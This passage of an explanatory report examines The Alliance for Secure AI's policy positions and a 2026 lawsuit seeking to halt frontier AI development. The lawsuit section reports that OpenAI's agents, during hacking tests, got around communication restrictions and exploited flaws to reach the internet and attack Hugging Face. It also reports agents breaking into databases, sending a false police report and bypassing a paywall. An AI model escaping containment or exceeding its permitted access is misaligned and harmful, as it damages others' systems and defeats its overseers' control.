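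Supporters of preemption also argue that delay helps China. In Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), the leaders of the super PAC network Leading the Future presented fast development and light regulation as crucial to the race with China. A coalition letter, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), said that fragmented state rules threaten national security. Its signatories wanted only temporary preemption, to give companies one predictable standard while Congress wrote a lasting law.

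Knapp answered that the patchwork had mostly not appeared. Illinois based its law on those of California and New York, so the leading states were converging on a "de-facto national standard". This is a fairly good reply about cost, at least for frontier safety laws. Those laws also put their heaviest duties on large developers, so the startups Sacks cited are a poor example of who would pay. But Knapp concedes much of Frazier's point, because if three states in effect set the rules for everyone, people in the other 47 have some reason to want Congress to do it instead.

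On China, Steinhauser said in a statement published by Sen. Todd Young (2026) that "American leadership in AI means nothing if the models we develop can't be trusted." This is a reason to have safety rules, but not a reason for states to write them, since a supporter of a strict national law could say the same thing.

### States' rights and the Republican split

With conservatives, the Alliance can also appeal to states' rights, the principle that Washington should let states govern themselves wherever the Constitution allows. Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organiser, told the Washington Examiner that states "should continue to lead on AI protections". The argument fits his political background, and it gives Republicans a reason to be wary of a single national rule, since a Democratic president could one day control it.

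The states' rights argument fits a federal floor less well. If Idaho wanted no AI testing rules at all, a floor would impose them anyway, because it only lets states add to the federal rules. A conservative who cared about state power for its own sake could reject both the Obernolte–Trahan draft and the Alliance's alternative. The Alliance seems to value state laws mainly because they exist and Congress has passed nothing comparable.

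Republicans are divided over preemption. Trump, Sacks, Cruz and the House leadership have backed overriding state laws. Obernolte, Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana sponsored bills that would do so in exchange for federal rules. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called preemption a "non-starter", and Senator Josh Hawley opposed the 2025 moratorium. Blackburn is harder to place. She welcomed Trump's framework as a roadmap, but Lawfare pointed out that her own draft would preserve any state child-safety law that protects minors better than the federal one, which would make the federal law a minimum standard on that subject.

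In early June 2026, the Alliance praised AI safety measures proposed in Florida, where Republicans under Governor Ron DeSantis were taking a harder line on the industry. Support from a Republican governor helped the Alliance because it made state AI laws harder to dismiss in front of conservatives as a Californian habit. Republican-led Texas and Utah already had AI laws.

### What the Alliance wants enacted

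On its priorities page, The Alliance for Secure AI calls for tests to check that models behave as intended and to find catastrophic risks. It does not specify there who should run the tests or whether the government could block a model that failed. The AI Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, is more specific and would require developers to submit their most advanced models for testing before deployment. Knapp cited the bill approvingly.

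The Alliance wants product liability law to cover foreseeable harms from AI, with extra protections for vulnerable people who use chatbots. It also wants the law never to treat an AI system as a legal person. Otherwise a company might argue that the system was responsible for a harm instead of the company, and victims could not collect damages from the system.

Its economic aims are less specific. It calls for openness about how AI affects employment, help for workers who change jobs, and broad sharing of the gains, but does not propose a tax or benefit to distribute them. It also calls on policymakers to plan for the energy and natural resources that data centres use.

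The page does not mention preemption or state laws. Congress could therefore enact most of the programme as one federal statute, which may be why the Alliance has been willing to support federal bills while fighting over preemption. In February 2026 Steinhauser endorsed Young's Future of AI Innovation Act, which would put federal AI standards and testing into law. The Great American AI Act later included text from that bill, so the Alliance was partly arguing against a package that contained provisions it had asked Congress to pass.

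### Chip exports and an agreement with China

The Alliance wants to keep the most advanced American chips from adversaries and close the loopholes they use to get them. Its sister organisation lobbied on several bills with that aim. Under the GAIN AI Act, chipmakers would have to offer scarce chips to American buyers before selling them to countries such as China. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips end up.

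These controls can support the agreement with China that Steinhauser was seeking by September 2026, according to Politico. A country with fewer advanced chips has fewer large data centres for inspectors to watch, and technology for locating chips could help each side check that the other is keeping its promises. Export limits also give American negotiators something to trade.

But trading the chip controls for an agreement would mean loosening them. China would probably ask for chips early in any negotiation, and the Alliance has not made clear whether it would accept that. The controls also give China a strong reason to build its own chips, which American officials could neither withhold nor easily track. And the Alliance says on its priorities page that it wants the United States to lead in "cutting-edge AI". An agreement to test models and share warnings could preserve that lead, but an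 agreement to slow development would probably weaken it. The controls are compatible with seeking an agreement if their purpose is to secure one, but not if their purpose is to win the race.

### Evidence that the Alliance affected the outcome

No public evidence shows that the Alliance changed the result of any of these fights. Its advertisements began the day before the Senate removed the moratorium, after Blackburn and others had been bargaining over it for weeks. Steinhauser had spoken to reporters a few days earlier, but that still left very little time to change senators' minds.

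The 2026 drafts moved in the Alliance's direction. The Foundation for American Innovation presented the FRONTIER Act as an answer to criticism of the earlier draft's preemption, but that criticism came from many groups. MacKenzie, in *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*, described a letter against the earlier draft from legislators in 42 states, led by a Massachusetts Democrat and an Ohio Republican. Two large unions also opposed the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Trahan's home state, a more direct way to pressure a sponsor than a press statement. Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

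Events probably influenced the White House more than any of these groups did. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, traced a marked change in the administration's attitude to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Trump ordered voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models a few weeks after Steinhauser and other allies asked him in a letter for mandatory ones. The letter may have helped, but officials were already worried when it arrived.

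There is better evidence that lawmakers find the Alliance's endorsement useful. Young's office published Steinhauser's endorsement, and Rep. George Whitesides listed the group among 13 backers of a July 2026 bill to help companies share warnings about AI threats. Google and the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute were also on the list. Searches found no sponsor who credited the Alliance with changing a bill, which would be stronger evidence of influence.

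## Pressure on AI companies and the 2026 lawsuit to stop new models

The Alliance also pressures AI companies directly. At first it did this mostly through public criticism. In September 2025, for example, it criticized Meta and OpenAI over harm to children. There is no sign that either company changed a product in response.

By the following month, OpenAI had sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. The recipients included Encode, the Future of Life Institute and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST). Some said OpenAI wanted information about their funders, especially Elon Musk, and their private messages about SB 53, the California transparency law. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates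 with subpoenas*, OpenAI replied that the subpoenas were part of its existing court case against Musk and were meant to preserve evidence.

Steinhauser told TechCrunch that OpenAI seemed to think its critics were part of a conspiracy, though the company did not subpoena the Alliance. The same week, David Sacks of the White House and Jason Kwon of OpenAI alleged that some safety advocates were serving themselves or hidden billionaires, as Zeff (2025) reported in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*. Musk would be an unlikely backer of the Alliance, which joined a coalition, led by LASST, that filed a court brief opposing his company xAI's position on disclosing training data. The Alliance is now also suing two of SpaceX's AI companies.

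In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. On 30 July, Steinhauser and J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, signed a letter organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asking the Trump administration for protections that would keep people safe and preserve America's lead in AI. Fifteen weeks later, the Alliance and Public Citizen asked a judge to stop the country's leading developers from building models more capable than their existing ones.

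### The plaintiffs and their evidence

Four nonprofits filed the complaint in San Francisco Superior Court on 12 November 2026: the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance, under its legal name. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, two OpenAI entities and two SpaceX entities. Matthew Platkin, a Democrat and former attorney general of New Jersey, leads their legal team. The team also includes Tyler Whitmer of LASST, one of the groups OpenAI had subpoenaed.

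It is unclear how much the Alliance shaped the case. It comes last in the list of plaintiffs, and *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, didn't name it. But CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) named it first. Its partners are further to the left than Steinhauser's usual allies. Public Citizen, for example, also campaigns for Medicare for All.

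The plaintiffs' best evidence is the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills internally when the agents found ways around restrictions on communication, then exploited software flaws to reach the internet. The account doesn't depend on campaigners, because OpenAI acknowledged the incident, Hugging Face published its own findings, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research looked into parts of it, as Hetzscholdt (2026) noted in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, a commentary on the 63-page complaint.

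Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs add four smaller examples at the start of the complaint. AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia. The news reports they cite attribute the first two to OpenAI's models and the last two to Anthropic's. Without comparable incidents from Google, Meta and SpaceX, the plaintiffs' case against those three will rest mainly on predictions.

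They quote predictions from the companies' own leaders. Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, said in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. They also cite a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

These quotations vary a good deal in value. Altman's is more than ten years old and sounds half like a joke, since his next sentence was about the great companies that people would create in the meantime. Amodei's figure is a personal estimate, and "really, really badly" could mean many things besides extinction. A court could make more use of the share-offering document that Anthropic amended two days before the lawsuit, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies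 list every risk they can think of in such documents, partly to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits. But they can also face penalties for false statements there, so Anthropic can't easily dismiss the warning as talk.

None of the five incidents involves a biological weapon, although the headline of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) refers to systems that "Proliferate Bioweapons and Cyberattacks". The evidence that such systems proliferate cyberattacks is much better than the evidence that they proliferate bioweapons.

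### From dangerous AI to unfair competition

The plaintiffs sued under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, whether or not it affects competition. A judge can stop such a practice with a court order called an injunction, but private plaintiffs can't win damages under the UCL.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) listed the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

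- letting AI systems build better AI systems, known as recursive self-improvement
- trying to create AGI or superintelligence
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that their developers may be unable to contain.

No California statute says that a company may not develop superintelligence, so the plaintiffs have to get there in steps.

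1. A business practice is "unlawful" under the UCL if it breaks almost any other law. A restaurant that ignores the health code, for instance, also violates the UCL.
2. California's Civil Code prohibits public nuisances. Its definition of a nuisance includes anything "injurious to health" and anything that obstructs the free use of property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people.
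3. The plaintiffs allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property such as computer systems, as Swenson reported. Those allegations match the two parts of the definition.
4. The companies do this in the course of business. If it is a public nuisance, it is therefore an unlawful business practice, and the judge can order them to stop.

Suing under the UCL has an advantage over an ordinary public nuisance claim, which a private party can normally bring only if it suffered a special injury. The plaintiffs can also argue that the companies' conduct is "unfair" under the UCL. California courts have never settled on one test for unfairness in cases like this, but a common one weighs the harm a practice does against its usefulness. Under that test, the judge would have to weigh a possible catastrophe against what better AI might do for medicine or the economy.

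Hacking is the easiest of the five practices to fit into this argument. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's booking system and makes it unusable, the hospital has plainly lost the use of its property. Developing superintelligence is much harder to fit because it hasn't yet made anyone ill or locked anyone out of a computer.

A 2017 California appeal court ruling gives the plaintiffs some help. The court largely upheld a public nuisance judgment against three companies over lead paint in homes, because they had promoted the paint while knowing it was dangerous. Executives' warnings about AI could similarly help show that their companies knew of the danger. But doctors had already measured lead's harm to children by then, and the judge's order dealt with paint already on the walls, while this lawsuit seeks to stop new models.

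### Diverted resources and the right to sue

Since 2004, when voters tightened the UCL, a private plaintiff has had to show that it lost money or property because of the practice it is suing over. None of the four nonprofits appears to be a victim of the hacking. They claim that they had to take resources away from planned work to deal with the dangers of each company's models.

California's Supreme Court accepted a claim of this type in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* in 2023. The association, which represents doctors, objected to the way the insurer Aetna discouraged them from referring patients outside its network. The association's staff spent at least 200 hours investigating the policy and advising doctors. The court held that staff time diverted in this way can count as lost money or property. The organisation must already have had a genuine mission that the practice threatens,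 and it must have spent the resources responding to that threat. Time spent on the lawsuit or preparing for it does not count.

The Alliance meets the first condition fairly easily, having warned about advanced AI for 17 months before it sued. The companies can still object that responding to AI incidents is the Alliance's ordinary job, so it diverted no resources. For example, if two employees had put aside a report on jobs in August to answer lawmakers' questions about Hugging Face, the Alliance could count those weeks as a loss, but the companies would answer that the two are paid to brief lawmakers. *Aetna* supports the Alliance here, since advising doctors was also ordinary work for a doctors' association.

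The Alliance will need specific evidence of its losses. In its account of the complaint, EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) mentioned that Irreplaceable had shifted resources to AI risks, but gave no example of a project that the Alliance delayed or a sum that it lost. The Alliance must also tie its losses to each defendant's conduct. For example, two weeks spent on an OpenAI incident would do little to show that Meta harmed the Alliance.

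The case could probably continue without the Alliance if one of the other three had a valid claim. It would have been weaker in federal court, because the US Supreme Court ruled in a 2024 case about the abortion drug mifepristone that an organisation can't gain the right to sue there merely by spending money to oppose something.

### What the order would stop

The plaintiffs want an injunction that would bar the companies from developing or deploying AI systems more capable than any they had on 12 November 2026. It would also bar them from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable systems.

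Existing models could stay on sale, including those behind the incidents in the complaint. This is awkward for the case because the best evidence concerns existing models, while the order is aimed at future ones. The plaintiffs answer that AI systems will keep becoming more capable, so the harm will grow with each new generation. That is a reason to worry about future models, but it doesn't explain why the current ones should keep running.

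The first part would also set a different limit for each company. Suppose Anthropic's best system on 12 November scored 70 on some test of ability and Meta's scored 50. Meta could not build a model that scored 60, though Anthropic could keep selling one that scored 70. A company that had a stronger, unreleased model that day could presumably still release it. The judge would also need to choose a test, since a new model may be better at mathematics and worse at writing.

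The second part depends on the meaning of "autonomously". The order would probably allow an engineer to ask an AI tool to write some code for an experiment, but not a system that chose its own experiments and ran them overnight. Much real work falls between those two cases.

### Obstacles in court

Even if the plaintiffs have the right to sue, they must persuade the judge that serious future harm is likely enough to justify stopping the work. Hetzscholdt found the plaintiffs' evidence of AI systems getting around safety controls credible, but thought the claims about human extinction speculative. He also objected that they equate incomplete understanding of AI models with having no real control over them. Aircraft and medicines are not perfectly predictable either, and regulators allow them because people can test them and limit the risks.

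The plaintiffs do not have to prove that a catastrophe will probably happen. If engineers agreed that a dam had a 25 percent chance of bursting, few judges would wait for the chance to pass 50 percent. But engineers can inspect a dam and calculate its load, and nobody has a comparable method for AI, so the parties would dispute whether the 25 percent figure has any basis. The comparison with aircraft also has a weakness, because a regulator must certify an aircraft before it can carry passengers, and no American agency certifies frontier AI.

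A judge may also doubt that a court should decide such a question. California appeal courts have allowed trial judges to refuse injunctions under the UCL that would make them do a regulator's job. This order would do that for years, because someone would have to check every new model against the limit. The companies could add that California has considered frontier AI and chose, in SB 53, to require openness about safety instead of forbidding development. However, that defence works only if a law permits the conduct, and a law regulating how developers report risks does not obviously permit whatever they build. The plaintiffs argue in the complaint that no industry has a "right to self-regulate" products this dangerous.

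At the federal level, Trump has mostly encouraged AI companies to police themselves, though he has said he is open to more safeguards. On 29 September, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord on superintelligence, which calls for companies to commission outside safety checks but has no compulsory timetable or penalties. None of this overrides a California statute, but an act of Congress could. A federal law that stopped states from regulating the development of models might also end the lawsuit, depending on its wording, so the Alliance now has another reason to oppose preemption.

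The order also wouldn't bind developers outside the case, such as those in China, which is awkward for a group that wants the United States to lead in AI. The agreement with China that Steinhauser favours would solve much of this problem, but the San Francisco court has no power to negotiate one.

### The companies' response and similar lawsuits

Meta declined to comment on the lawsuit, and the other companies did not immediately respond to reporters. Bot Mutiny found no ruling and no formal response from any defendant as of 13 November, and searches found neither by early December. This silence means little so far, because defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after they receive the papers. Even a company that received them on the day of filing would have until 12 December. The companies can all keep releasing models until a judge orders otherwise.

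States had already asked courts for something similar. Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September Florida asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. Those states want to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure those models are aligned with human values.

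Both requests include a condition that OpenAI could meet, but published accounts mention no such condition for the first part of the order the Alliance wants. After Florida's filing, OpenAI said it had paused training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The pause came before the nonprofits sued, so their lawsuit didn't cause it.

Bot Mutiny mentioned a separate lawsuit with the opposite complaint, which accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow down. A court order that applied to all five developers would avoid that accusation, because the companies would be obeying a judge rather than making a deal. It would also ease the competition that, according to the plaintiffs, pushes each firm to build more capable systems. An executive who wanted to slow down but feared losing ground to rivals might privately see some use in such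 an order.

### Steinhauser's reasons and the "middle ground"

Steinhauser said the lawsuit was a response to executives who had warned of catastrophic risks but carried on regardless. According to EconoTimes, he said they had admitted that they "cannot reliably control" the technology. He made much the same complaint when the Alliance started, but drew a milder conclusion from it in 2025.

Searches found no public reaction to the lawsuit from a prominent conservative or another AI safety organisation. Florida's motion shows that at least one Republican official is willing to ask a court to restrain an AI developer, though Uthmeier acted on behalf of a state and left room for development to continue. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories had asked the US government in July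 for help in building the tools for a slowdown. Signatories might welcome the lawsuit, or might object to a judge setting the pace of AI development.

In 2025, Politico described the Alliance as pursuing a "middle-ground approach", which is hard to apply to the lawsuit. The group was not asking for a halt around the time of its launch, International Business Times reported, and the testing standards on its priorities page are based on the assumption that companies will keep making advanced models.

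The Alliance's aims may still be the same. Steinhauser has said that companies should show they can control their systems before building superintelligence. A freeze would enforce that condition if the judge were willing to lift it for a company that succeeded, and California courts can change an injunction when the facts change. The facts had also changed since 2025, when the Alliance could not have pointed to anything like the Hugging Face attack. Four organisations also had to agree on the complaint, and lawyers often ask for more in a complaint than they expect to get.

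The order would stop far more than superintelligence. It would prohibit even a slightly better successor to a current model, however many safety tests the new model had passed. The Alliance could show that it still holds its earlier position by naming the safety tests that would be enough to end the freeze.
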